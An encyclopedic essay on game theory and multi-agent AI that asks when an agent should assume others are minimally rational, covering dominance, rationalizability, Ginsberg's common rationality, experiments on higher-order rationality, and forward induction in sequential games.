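# Whether and when AI agents should assume other agents are minimally rational

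## What it means to call an agent minimally rational

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it wants and believes, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. When several agents interact, how well each one does depends partly on what the others do, so each has to predict the others. A common starting assumption is that the others are minimally rational, meaning that they never knowingly choose an option that is worse for them than another available option, whatever everyone else does. This assumption is modest, since even a selfish or badly misinformed agent can satisfy it. But it can be false, and an agent that wrongly relies on it may do worse as a result.

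In 1985, the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg described a simple case in which two robots are due to meet and each has to fetch a part on the way. Suppose each robot knows all the relevant facts: where the parts are, when the meeting is, and that the other robot also has a part to collect. A robot could know all this and still go somewhere else. To plan on the other's arrival, each robot must also assume that the other is sensible enough to act on these facts.

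### Ginsberg's game

Ginsberg also used a small game for two players who move at the same time. One picks a row of the table, A or B, and the other picks a column, C or D. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1984), an early attempt to give artificial agents a theory of bargaining, uses the same numbers under different labels.

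| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Row plays B** | 2, 5 | 0, 1 |

A payoff is a number representing how much a player wants an outcome. A strategy is one of the options open to a player or, in a game with several moves, a complete plan for all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) models a belief as a set of probabilities over what the other players will do. A strategy's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. A best reply to a belief is a strategy whose expected payoff is at least as high as that of every other strategy.

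If the row player gives probability *q* to column choosing C, its expected payoff is 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q* from A and 2*q* from B. A is better by 2 − *q*, which is at least 1 under every possible belief because *q* cannot exceed 1. The comparison also works without probabilities, since A gives 3 rather than 2 if column chooses C, and 2 rather than 0 if it doesn't. Game theorists say that A strictly dominates B, and they call B a strictly dominated option. A minimally rational row player that understands the table does not choose B.

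Unlike row, column has to predict the other player's choice, because neither of its options dominates. D is better against A (2 rather than 1), and C is much better against B (5 rather than 1). If column assumes row is minimally rational, it can rule out B, and D is then the best reply. If it thinks row is equally likely to choose either option, C is better, worth 3 on average compared with 1.5 for D. D becomes the better choice only when column thinks A is more than four times as likely as B. Column's choice therefore depends on whether row is minimally rational, and the table does not contain that information.

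Much of game theory assumes by convention that players are rational. In the usual treatment of games where players are unsure of the payoffs, everyone chooses optimally given their information, and nobody considers that an opponent might not. Epistemic game theory, which models players' beliefs explicitly, drops this convention and lets players believe that others will choose irrationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom the acts of other agents are, like natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". On that view, an agent can hold beliefs about whether another agent is rational, and evidence can bear on those beliefs.

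### Options that no belief could justify

In finite games, minimal rationality forbids exactly the strictly dominated strategies, because a strategy is strictly dominated if and only if it is not a best reply to any belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* gives a proof, and Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, calls the result the Wald-Pearce Lemma. The game theorist David Pearce published it in 1984, but Abraham Wald had found a related theorem in statistics in the 1940s.

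An option can be dominated by a mixed strategy, which is a random choice with fixed probabilities. Suppose one option yields a payoff of 3 if the opponent goes left and 0 if the opponent goes right, a second yields 0 for left and 3 for right, and a third yields 1 either way. Neither of the first two beats the third in both cases, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them does, because it yields 1.5 on average whichever way the opponent goes. As the lemma requires, no belief about the opponent makes the third option best, because at least one of the first two always has an expected payoff of 1.5 or more.

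If an alternative gives a higher payoff in every case, it also gives a higher payoff on any weighted average of the cases, so the dominated strategy is never a best reply. The converse is harder to prove, because a strategy that is never a best reply might lose to a different alternative under each belief, and the lemma requires a single alternative that beats it in every case. The proof uses an artificial game in which the player's payoff is the amount by which it outdoes the original strategy, and an opponent tries to keep that amount small. Since the original strategy is never a best reply, the player can outdo it under any belief about the opponent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees one mixed strategy that outdoes it whatever the opponent does.

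With more than one opponent, the equivalence holds only if beliefs can treat the opponents' choices as correlated. For example, a driver might be sure that two oncoming cars will keep to the same side of the road without knowing which side. If beliefs must treat the opponents' choices as independent, some games contain strategies that are not strictly dominated but are not best replies to any permitted belief.

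The lemma also shows how weak the assumption is. If an agent chooses an undominated option, some belief would justify that choice, but the belief may be absurd and the agent may not hold it. The epistemic literature defines a rational player more strictly, as one that maximises expected payoff given the beliefs it actually has. An outsider who cannot see those beliefs can usually check only the weaker standard.

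### Two other uses of the phrase

"Minimal rationality" has other meanings in the literature, and one of them is close to the opposite. Ginsberg listed four assumptions that a player might make about the others:

- **Minimal rationality:** the others may do anything. In the words of Rosenschein and Genesereth, who use the same label, they "may be moving randomly".
- **Separate rationality:** the others move rationally.
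- **Independence:** the others' moves do not depend on one's own. Rosenschein and Genesereth call this "unique" rationality and treat the others' moves as fixed in advance.
- **Common rationality:** the others choose by the same procedure as oneself, an assumption that Ginsberg went on to defend.

What is minimal in Ginsberg's sense is the amount assumed, which is nothing. A coin would qualify.

Sometimes an agent can choose well without assuming anything about its opponent. Rosenschein and Genesereth give a game in which row's first option pays it 1 or 0, depending on column, and its second pays 3 or 2. The worst result of the second option is better than the best result of the first, so row can choose the second even against a random or malevolent opponent. In the game in the table, both players need to assume something about each other. Suppose row suspected that column would answer A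 with D and B with C. Then A and B would both bring row 2, and row would have no reason to prefer A. The argument that A is better whatever column does therefore works only if column's move is not a response to row's. For the same reason, Rosenschein and Genesereth have column assume both that row is rational and that row's move is independent of column's before it chooses D.

An agent that assumes nothing about its opponents must also consider very odd ones. Rosenschein and Genesereth describe one in their bargaining model, where each side submits a set of deals it would accept. This opponent agrees to a player's favourite deal only if that player has also offered a bad one, and otherwise agrees to nothing. Ginsberg's minimal rationality does not exclude such an opponent, and a player facing it may be right to offer a deal it does not want.

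In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) takes up a question from the philosophy of mind, which is how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires at all. Cherniak answers that it must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would tend to satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. It must also draw some of the sound inferences that its beliefs and goals call for.

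Minimal rationality is a standard somewhere between perfect rationality and no rationality at all, and the argument for it rules out both extremes. Perfect rationality is too much to ask of any finite creature. Many mathematicians who accept the axioms of number theory have wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) follows from them, and nobody concludes from their failure to find out that they don't really accept the axioms. But an agent must have some rationality for its beliefs to help us predict its actions. Suppose a man who does not want to drown supposedly believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that he is standing below the dam. If he never drew conclusions from beliefs like these, attributing them to him would not help us predict anything he does.

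Cherniak saw that a creature moving at random would eventually perform many appropriate actions by accident. He therefore added a requirement of "negative rationality", under which the agent must also refrain from enough inappropriate actions. The coin that passes Ginsberg's test does not meet this requirement.

Cherniak's standard also differs from the dominance standard in being deliberately vague, applying to an agent's conduct as a whole, and varying with the kind of creature. For human beings, it takes account of which inferences are hard and whether the relevant beliefs come to mind at the same time. The dominance standard precisely defines one kind of mistake and ignores most of what an agent might infer. A player who once picks B in Ginsberg's game because he forgot what he knew about the payoffs is still rational enough for Cherniak, but fails the dominance standard if it is read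 strictly. Allowing for rare slips brings the two standards closer, and some such allowance seems unavoidable with real agents. The word "knowingly" also allows for an agent's limits. Anyone can see that A beats B in a two-by-two table, but in a game with thousands of strategies the comparison may be too hard for the agent, and choosing a dominated option then shows limited reasoning more than disregard for its own interests.

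### Kindness, shared goals and accuracy

A minimally rational agent, as described so far, need not be pleasant to deal with. In the table, when column plays C, row gains one point by choosing A over B, and column loses four. Row's choice is perfectly rational, but column would do better on average with a partner who chose between A and B by tossing a coin.

Artificial intelligence was slow to pull these things apart. In the early 1980s the researchers who worked on systems of several agents mostly gave those agents identical or at least compatible goals. The agents traded data freely and carried out whatever tasks the others requested. Rosenschein and Genesereth named this the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. One of their examples is an automated secretary that has to arrange a meeting with another secretary. It represents its owner's wishes, and has no reason to give up a convenient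 hour as a favour. It can still be rational, and the other secretary can negotiate with it on that basis. (They dropped the assumption that other agents are rational as well, at least as something to take for granted, which is how they came to need a list like Ginsberg's. In a companion work on agents that cannot exchange messages, Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein (1986), in *Cooperation Without Communication*, took up the harder case.)

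Minimal rationality is also distinct from sharing a goal. Rosenschein and Genesereth imagine autonomous land vehicles in a combat zone. Two vehicles from allied armies may have different objectives, while two from opposing armies may both prefer to avoid a fight for now. An enemy that looks after its own interests is to that extent predictable, and it may be open to a deal. Robots building a space station together share the goal of finishing it, but they can still get in each other's way when one runs low on fuel. Sharing that goal does not guarantee that any of them will pursue it sensibly.

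Rationality differs from reliability, which is how often an agent gets things right, because Cherniak defines rational action relative to the agent's own beliefs, which may be false. His opening example is from Sherlock Holmes. Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". Holmes's opponent wrongly believes there is a fire, runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place. The plan works because Holmes can count on a rational response to a false belief. An agent can therefore be easy to predict and still be a poor source of information about the world, so relying on its reports requires different evidence from predicting its next move.

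### Mutual and common belief

Agents have mutual belief in rationality when each believes that the others are rational. They have common belief in rationality when each also believes that the others believe this, believes that they believe that, and so on without end. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the analogous notion, common knowledge, in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, and game theorists routinely assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge or common belief.

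The game in the table requires almost none of this. Row needs no belief about column's rationality, and column needs only to believe that row is rational, given that their moves are independent. A small change to the game makes a further layer of belief matter. Give row a third option, E, that pays it nothing against C and 4 against D, and let column get 1 from C and 2 from D when row plays E. Row still has no reason to play B, so a column player that believes row is rational will play D, which is better for it against both A and E. Row would then do best with E. But to count on D, row has to believe more than that column is rational, because C is a rational choice for a column player who expects B. Row must also believe that column believes row is rational, which mutual belief does not include. If row doubts this, A is safer because it guarantees a payoff of at least 2.

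Longer chains of reasoning need more layers of belief, and common belief supplies them all. That is a lot to assume about a stranger, especially since "belief" in this literature normally means probability 1. A much weaker assumption is often enough. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's bargaining model, a rational agent can exclude any deal that is worse for everyone than some other deal if it knows the other agents are rational. The others need the same knowledge to do this, but they don't need to know that everyone else has it.

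## Reasons to start from the assumption, and what it costs

In Ginsberg's game, a column player that assumes row is minimally rational expects A and plays D. If column gives A a probability of *p*, D's expected payoff is 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, and C's is *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*. These are equal at *p* = 0.8, so column should act on the inference only if it is at least 80% sure that row will play A.

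The threshold is that high because an agent loses more from a wrong prediction than it gains from a right one. D yields 1 more than C when row plays A, but 4 less when row plays B. In general, suppose that an agent relying on a prediction gains *G* if the prediction is right and loses *L* if it is wrong. If the prediction is right with probability *p*, relying on it is worthwhile when *pG* is at least (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that *p* must be at least *L*/(*L* + *G*).

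Column can be 80% sure that row will play A without being 80% sure that row is rational, because an irrational row might play A by luck. If an irrational row would toss a coin, 60% confidence in row's rationality is enough (0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8). If an irrational row would always play B, column needs 80% confidence. So column also needs some view of what irrational players do, which the default assumption of rationality doesn't provide.

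The inference also depends on knowing what row wants. Suppose row cares about column, and adds a fraction *w* of column's payoff to its own. Against C, A is then worth 3 + *w* to row and B is worth 2 + 5*w*, so B is better once *w* exceeds a quarter. Such a row player is rational to play B if it expects C. A column player that relied on the printed payoffs and played D would get 1 because it was wrong about row's goals.

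### Deleting options in rounds

Many games need more than one inference of this kind. Here is the larger version of Ginsberg's game, in which row has a third option, E:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Row plays B** | 2, 5 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays E** | 0, 1 | 4, 2 |

A beats B in both columns, so we can delete B. In the remaining rows, D always gives the column player 2 and C always gives 1, so we can delete C. Now E gives the row player 4 and A gives 2, so we can delete A, which leaves only E and D.

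Game theorists call this procedure iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. In each round, they delete every strategy that another strategy, pure or mixed, strictly dominates in the remaining game. They stop when no strictly dominated strategies remain. In a finite game, the order of deletion doesn't affect the result.

The first round requires only that the row player is rational, but each later round requires another layer of belief. Some games require many layers, such as the one in which everyone tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess.

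These beliefs need not be certain, but doubts at one layer affect the next. If row gives probability *q* to D, its expected payoff is 4*q* from E and 3 − *q* from A, so row should choose E only if *q* is above 0.6. Column should choose D only if it gives B a probability of at most 0.2. Row therefore has to estimate how confident column is about row, which is harder than judging whether column understands the payoff table.

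In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently developed a closely related idea, rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief that gives weight only to opponents' strategies that are themselves best replies to beliefs of the same kind, and so on. By the Wald-Pearce lemma, the rationalizable strategies of a finite two-player game are exactly the ones that survive iterated deletion. With more players, rationalizability can exclude more strategies than iterated deletion does if each player must treat the others' choices as independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Bernheim's and Pearce's papers among the early works that contrasted the study of players' beliefs with the search for better versions of equilibrium.

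Rationalizability does not require anyone's beliefs to be correct, unlike Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. Two players can each have a good reason for choosing a rationalizable strategy and still be badly surprised by the result.

### Making sense of behaviour

Some philosophers argue that nobody can understand another agent without first assuming that it is broadly rational. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. What people say depends on what they believe and on what their words mean, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that the speaker is mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, and to work out the meanings from there.

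Charity also applies between speakers of the same language. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and a friend admires the handsome "yawl", which is another kind of two-masted sailing boat. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently, and attributing to him a strange belief about the boat would be a poor interpretation.

Daniel Dennett's version is more practical. One could predict a chess computer's moves by studying its circuits (the physical stance) or its program (the design stance), but both are hard work. It is usually easier to treat the machine as if it wanted to win and knew the position, and to expect a good move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. One works out what a thing ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

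These are good reasons to start by looking for a sensible explanation of what another agent does, but weaker reasons to bet on its next move. We can still interpret a chess player who leaves her queen undefended as wanting to win, because the rest of her play fits that aim. Charity, much like Cherniak's standard, requires an agent to make sense on the whole, whereas column's bet depends on row avoiding one particular mistake on one occasion. Dennett's argument also holds only if the intentional stance works. If the computer has a loose wire, the physical stance gives better predictions.

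Charity can also make the default useless for prediction. An observer who sees row play B can always make the move look rational by revising its view of row's goals, for example by deciding that row is generous, and it can do the same if the next move looks foolish. An observer who does this every time will never find anyone irrational, but it will also never predict anything. For the default to be useful as a prediction, column needs some evidence of what row wants other than the move it is trying to explain.

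### How often people are rational

Experiments can measure whether people meet the standard. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, did this with games in which four players form a ring. Each player's earnings depend on their own choice and the next player's, with Player 1 following Player 4. Each player has three options, and one of Player 4's strictly dominates the other two.

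Player 4 only needs to be rational to find the right option. Player 3 has to believe that Player 4 is rational. Player 2 has to believe that Player 3 is rational and believes Player 4 is rational, and Player 1 needs one more layer of belief. According to Kneeland's *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"*, each of the 116 subjects played all four positions in two games, making eight choices with at least 90 seconds for each. They did not learn what others had chosen until the end, when Kneeland paid them for one game picked at random.

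The two games differed only in Player 4's earnings, which Kneeland changed so that a different option was dominant. This change makes it possible to distinguish reasoning from luck. Player 3's earnings table is the same in both games, so a subject in that position who ignores Player 4's incentives has no reason to change their choice, while one who relies on Player 4's rationality should switch. The method assumes that people do not react to changes too far along the ring for their level of reasoning. Most subjects' choices fitted this assumption well, and 79 of the 116 subjects exactly matched one of the predicted patterns of eight choices.

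The table gives the share of subjects at each level or above. The last column, calculated from these shares with the threshold formula, shows the largest loss an agent should risk for a gain of 1 when it relies on a person drawn at random from this group. This is on the pessimistic assumption that everyone below the level would make the damaging choice.

| What the other person must be | Share of subjects | Largest loss worth risking for a gain of 1 |
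|---|---|---|
| Rational | 93% | 13.3 |
| Rational, and believes others are rational | 71% | 2.4 |
| The same, with second-order belief | 44% | 0.8 |
| The same, with third-order belief | 22% | 0.3 |

In Ginsberg's game, column risks 4 to gain 1 by playing D, which would be a good bet against someone from this group. In the larger game, row risks 3 to gain 2 by choosing E over A, a ratio of 1.5. Row needs a partner who is rational and trusts row's rationality, but this is still a good bet. When a choice depends on further levels of trust, fewer than half of the subjects qualify as partners, and an agent should rely on them only when it has more to gain than to lose.

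These numbers may depend on the particular games. Jin (2016), in *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, noticed that in Kneeland's first game the correct option for Players 1, 2 and 3 was also the row with the largest total payoff, so people who simply picked that row would have looked like careful reasoners. Jin ran two new pairs of games with Berkeley undergraduates, 96 in each group. The table gives the percentage of choices that agreed with iterated deletion, including those from the 80 subjects in Kneeland's main treatment.

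| | Player 4 | Player 3 | Player 2 | Player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kneeland, first game** | 95.0 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 82.5 |
| **Kneeland, second game** | 98.8 | 78.8 | 47.5 | 41.3 |
| **Jin, first pair, game 1** | 99.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 | 41.7 |
| **Jin, first pair, game 2** | 97.9 | 84.4 | 59.4 | 55.8 |
| **Jin, second pair, game 1** | 99.0 | 45.2 | 16.8 | 10.5 |
| **Jin, second pair, game 2** | 99.0 | 79.2 | 35.4 | 43.8 |

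The Player 4 column varies little because almost everybody takes a plainly dominant option, whatever the other numbers are. The rest of the table varies much more. In Jin's first pair of games, the correct option never had the largest total, and the distribution of levels was close to Kneeland's. In the first game of the second pair, Jin gave the correct options of Players 1 to 3 the lowest totals and included zeros in them. Only 45% of the subjects in Player 3's position then relied on Player 4 to choose the dominant option, although 99% of those in Player 4's position chose it. The share of subjects with at least third-order rationality was about 10% with the second pair, compared with more than 40% with the first.

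Kneeland's 71% is therefore not a fixed fact about people. When Jin allowed one deviation, many subjects (35% in the second group) chose rationally as Player 4 but did not fit any of the predicted patterns. They also had at most 60 seconds for each game, which may have made their choices noisier. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can invalidate the level an experiment assigns to someone, and they propose a new class of ring games to address this.

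Jin's Player 3 result suggests that people are better at being rational than at trusting others to be. Beard and Beil (1994), in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?*, had already found this in a sequential two-player game. Nearly everyone maximised their own payoff when it was their turn, yet apparently rational people were often unwilling to rely on others to do so. According to an unsigned course page on CoCalc, *Ring Game, Terri Kneeland (Econometrica 2015)*, 76 of the 80 subjects in the main treatment of Kneeland's first game chose Player 4's dominant option, and relying on that choice was Player 3's best reply to the choices people actually made.

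Some of this reluctance comes from doubt about others and some from the difficulty of the reasoning. In another of Jin's experiments, about half of the subjects who showed two or three steps of reasoning could have taken more but held back because of their beliefs, while the rest had reached their limit. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) concluded in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* that limited ability did not explain departures from common belief in rationality for at least 60% of their subjects. So the default, held at one layer, may be more accurate than many people's expectations of each other. But these results come from people reading small payoff tables, and we can infer little from them about harder decisions or other kinds of agents.

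### Coordinating without a message

Agents who share the default can sometimes act together without communicating. In the larger game, row and column can arrive at E and D this way if they know the payoffs and have the required beliefs about each other. Neither has to make a promise or trust the other's good will.

This works only if deletion leaves one outcome, and in many simple games it deletes nothing. Aumann and Sorin (1989) give an example in which the players' interests coincide perfectly. If both choose their first option they get 2 each, if both choose their second they get 1 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. The second option is the best reply for a player who thinks the other will choose it with a probability above two-thirds, and the other may choose it for the same reason. So even common belief in rationality does not rule out the worse outcome of 1 each.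 Aumann and Sorin conclude that cooperation does not follow from individual rationality without some further qualification.

Even when the default determines what the players choose, the result is not always good. In Ginsberg's original game, it leads them to A and D, which gives each player 2. With B and C, the row player would still have received 2 and the column player would have received 5.

### Ginsberg's stronger assumption

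Ginsberg wanted agents to do better than this, so he argued for a stronger default, which he called common rationality. Under it, an agent assumes that the others choose by the same procedure it does. The agent should then evaluate the whole procedure, since changing it would change everyone's moves together. Genesereth and colleagues also argued that applying the idea of rationality to decision procedures, as well as to individual actions, has advantages.

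Ginsberg's cooperation theorem is easiest to see when one combination of moves is better for every player than any other combination. Suppose the agents share a procedure that picks some other combination. If they changed it in this one case so that each agent played its part in the best combination, they would all gain, because they all use the procedure. A procedure that cannot be improved on must therefore pick the best combination, which gives both players 2 in Aumann and Sorin's game.

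The same reasoning has a more controversial result in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so minimally rational players defect and get 1 each. But two players who follow the same fixed procedure in the same position must make the same move. Their only possible outcomes are 3 each and 1 each, so the better procedure is to cooperate.

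Common rationality can therefore recommend a strictly dominated option, so it is not simply the default with something added. The disagreement is about whether the players' moves are independent. On the dominance view, the other player's move is fixed, and defecting brings 2 more if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects. On Ginsberg's view, a player should ignore outcomes in which the two moves differ, because they can't occur. His reply is strong if the players really share a procedure. If they only hope that they do, the dominance argument applies again, and a player who cooperates with an ordinary defector gets nothing.

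Ginsberg proposed building the assumption into agents. A designer who programs a whole team can make common rationality true by giving every member the same procedure. The agents then have good reason to assume it of each other, though this gives them no reason to assume it of agents outside the team.

Even inside such a team, a shared procedure can fail when the situation is symmetric and the agents need to do different things. Suppose two robots reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and one has to wait for the other. If they follow the same procedure with the same information, they will both go or both wait. Choosing at random helps only partly, because if each independently goes with probability *x*, the chance that exactly one goes is 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is never more than a half.

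It also fails when the agents expect different situations. In the simplest case, a robot that has not heard that the meeting has moved follows the same rule as its partner and goes to the wrong place. A less obvious case arises when agents evaluate procedures. In Ginsberg's game, an agent that expects to be row half the time and column half the time should want everyone's procedure to produce B and C, which gives it 3.5 on average but again has row playing a dominated option. An agent that expects to be row more than 80% of the time should prefer A and C, which gives row 3. Two agents with expectations this different each have reason to want a procedure that the other would reject, so neither can assume that the other is using the same procedure.

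### The case for assuming nothing

An agent could also drop the default and attend only to what others do. The decision theorists Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued in 1982 that in a game played once, a player needs only an opinion about how the opponent will behave. Its other opinions, including any about the opponent's rationality, matter only insofar as they affect that one. If column has watched row play A 95 times in 100, it can use that frequency as its *p* and play D without a theory of why row plays A.

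That is right, but the agent still needs a basis for its opinion. On a first meeting there is no record to consult, and a record from one game can mislead in another. In Kneeland's experiment, nearly all subjects playing as Player 4 chose their first option in the first game and their third in the second, where the payoffs were different. An observer who had only counted choices in the first game would have predicted the second badly, whereas one who assumed minimal rationality and looked at the new payoffs would have predicted it correctly.

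An agent loses nothing by making no assumption about others when it has an option that is best whatever they do, as row does in the original game. Column has no such option and can do worse without the assumption. Suppose it meets 100 strangers in row's position, of whom 93 play A and 7 play B. Column earns 193 if it always plays D, but only 128 if it always plays C, as it would if it thought A and B equally likely. (It could also guarantee an average total of 180 by choosing C at random a fifth of the time.) But if only 70 of the strangers play A, D earns 170 and C earns 220.

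A large enough possible loss can make it better not to assume rationality, even when almost everyone is rational. If column lost 9 from playing D against B instead of gaining 1, then with 93 of the strangers still rational, D would yield 123 in total, less than the 128 from C. An agent has most reason to assume nothing when it would lose far more from one wrong prediction than it usually gains from a right one, and when the prediction depends on several layers of beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

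## What a surprising move should change

In the games so far, each player chooses without seeing the other's move. When players take turns, one of them may see a move he had ruled out, and he has to interpret it before choosing his own. A surprising move isn't necessarily irrational, so he need not give up the default. He based his prediction on assumptions about the other player's goals and beliefs as well as her rationality. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but he often can't tell which from the move alone.

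*Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and Manili, 2021) distinguishes updating a belief from revising it. An observer who gave the move some probability beforehand can update by dropping the possibilities that the move excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If he gave it a probability of zero, he has nothing left to rescale and must revise, which means forming a new belief. Game theorists have proposed several rules for forming one, and different rules can lead to opposite choices.

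### Entering a game instead of taking 2

Suppose player 1 can take a payoff of 2, in which case player 2 also gets 2. Alternatively, she can enter a second game, in which both players choose at the same time:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both players want to coordinate, but player 1 prefers T and L, while player 2 prefers B and R. Suppose player 2 thinks player 1 expects him to play R. Entering would then bring her at most 1, so he is certain she will take the 2, but she enters.

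If player 2 now gives T a probability of *p*, L is worth *p* to him and R is worth 3(1 − *p*). He should give way and play L only if *p* is at least 75%.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, define strong belief as a belief that a player holds at the outset and keeps for as long as the observed moves do not contradict it. Stalnaker independently proposed much the same idea and called it robust belief. If player 2 strongly believes that player 1 is rational, he looks for a rational plan that begins with entering. The only such plan that can be rational is to enter and then play T, which pays her 3 if he plays L, because entering and then playing B pays at most 1 and she could have had 2. So he expects T and plays L. If player 1 foresees this, she enters and gets 3, and he gets 1.

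This kind of reasoning, which treats an unexpected move as deliberate and infers its purpose, is called forward induction. The earliest example Battigalli and Siniscalchi know of comes from the game theorist Elon Kohlberg. Here the inference works because player 1 gives up a sure payoff of 2 by entering, which only someone hoping for 3 would do.

Player 1 has to trust player 2 to reason this way, but she doesn't need to be certain. If he plays L with probability *q*, entering and playing T is worth 3*q*, so she should do it if *q* is at least two-thirds. In Kneeland's main results, 71% of subjects were rational and believed that others were, which would be just enough. But those subjects never had to explain a move they had thought impossible, so the experiment doesn't measure how many would have kept that belief after seeing one.

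How a player should respond to a surprising move depends on exactly what he strongly believes. Player 2 started with two beliefs about player 1, that she is rational and that she expects R. Her entering is compatible with either belief but not with both. If he strongly believes that she is rational, he gives up the belief that she expects R. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that he might instead have strongly believed only the combination, as a single hypothesis. Entry refutes that hypothesis, and he can then decide that she is irrational and play R.

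Player 2's response also depends on which explanations he considers possible. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, imagine a society with a "lady's choice" convention. Everyone takes it for granted that a woman in a game like this will go for her own best payoff, and that everyone else thinks so too. In the version above, the equivalent convention is that player 2 always goes for his payoff of 3. A rational player 1 who accepts the convention never enters. If she does enter, player 2 has no rational explanation for it, so his strong belief no longer limits what he may think, and he may well play R. The prediction is narrower when the players consider more beliefs possible. If player 1 might believe anything about player 2, he must infer from her entry that she will play T, whereas under the convention he may infer nothing from it.

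### Slips and fresh starts

In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed treating unexpected moves as slips. In his "trembling hand" model, players nearly always do what they intend, but they have a tiny chance of choosing any other option by mistake. The mistakes are independent, so one slip does not make another more likely.

On this view, player 2 should think that player 1 meant to stay out and take the 2, but entered by accident. He has learned nothing about her expectations, so he still thinks she expects him to play R. He therefore predicts that she will play B, and he plays R. Player 1 was right to plan to stay out, and both players would have received 2 if she had done so.

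Most formal models of games cannot describe such an accident, because they treat a player's plan and behaviour as the same thing. *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) separates the two. In its analysis of this game, player 2 can believe that player 1 planned to stay out, and to play B if she somehow ended up inside. He then sees her entry as a departure from that plan, but still expects her to play B.

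Neither reading is always right, and an observer with some experience of such games can compare them. Suppose that a fraction *x* of people in player 1's position enter deliberately and play T, while the others mean to stay out but enter by mistake 1% of the time and then play B. Player 2 should play L if deliberate entrants are at least three times as common as accidental ones, which is true once *x* reaches about 3%. So when mistakes are rare, forward induction is the better guide even if only a small share of people enter deliberately.

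Perea (2014), in *Belief in the opponentsʼ future rationality*, studies a rule under which a player believes, at every stage, that the others will choose rationally from then on. The rule does not require any particular explanation of past moves. After player 1 enters, the 2 she gave up no longer matters. T is rational for her if she thinks the probability that player 2 will play L is at least a quarter, and B is rational if she thinks it is a quarter or less. Player 2 can therefore expect either T or B, and can rationally play L or R. If he assumed that player 1 had entered by mistake, he would keep his old prediction, but belief in future rationality also lets him change it, as long as he expects rational play in the rest of the game.

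The least demanding of these rules requires everyone's rationality to be common belief only when the game begins. Ben-Porath (1997) examines its consequences in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backwards Induction in Perfect-Information Games*. Players need not keep this belief after a complete surprise, so Player 2 may respond to entry with L or R, depending on the new belief he forms.

This rule has an awkward consequence when a move is very unlikely but not ruled out. Suppose player 2 was certain that player 1 was rational but gave entry a one-in-a-million chance. Since entering and playing B is irrational, he must have put all of that chance on her entering and playing T. When she enters, he can update in the ordinary way, so he expects T and plays L. If he had given entry no chance at all, he could have played R. A tiny difference in his initial belief thus greatly changes what he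 may do, and few people could say which of the two beliefs they held.

### The backward-induction paradox

The same question is behind a long dispute about games in which players take turns to stop or continue. In this version of the centipede game, which Battigalli and Siniscalchi use, the game ends as soon as someone stops:

| Stage | Who chooses | Payoffs for stopping (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|
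| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 0, 2 |
| 3 | Player 1 | 3, 1 |
| 4 | Player 2 | 2, 4 |
| Nobody stops | | 5, 3 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At stage 4, player 2 prefers 4 to 3, so he stops. At stage 3, player 1 expects this and prefers 3 to 2, so she stops. At stage 2, player 2 expects to get 1 if he continues, so he stops for 2. At stage 1, player 1 expects to get 0 if she continues, so she stops for 1 and player 2 gets 0. Both would have done much better if neither had stopped.

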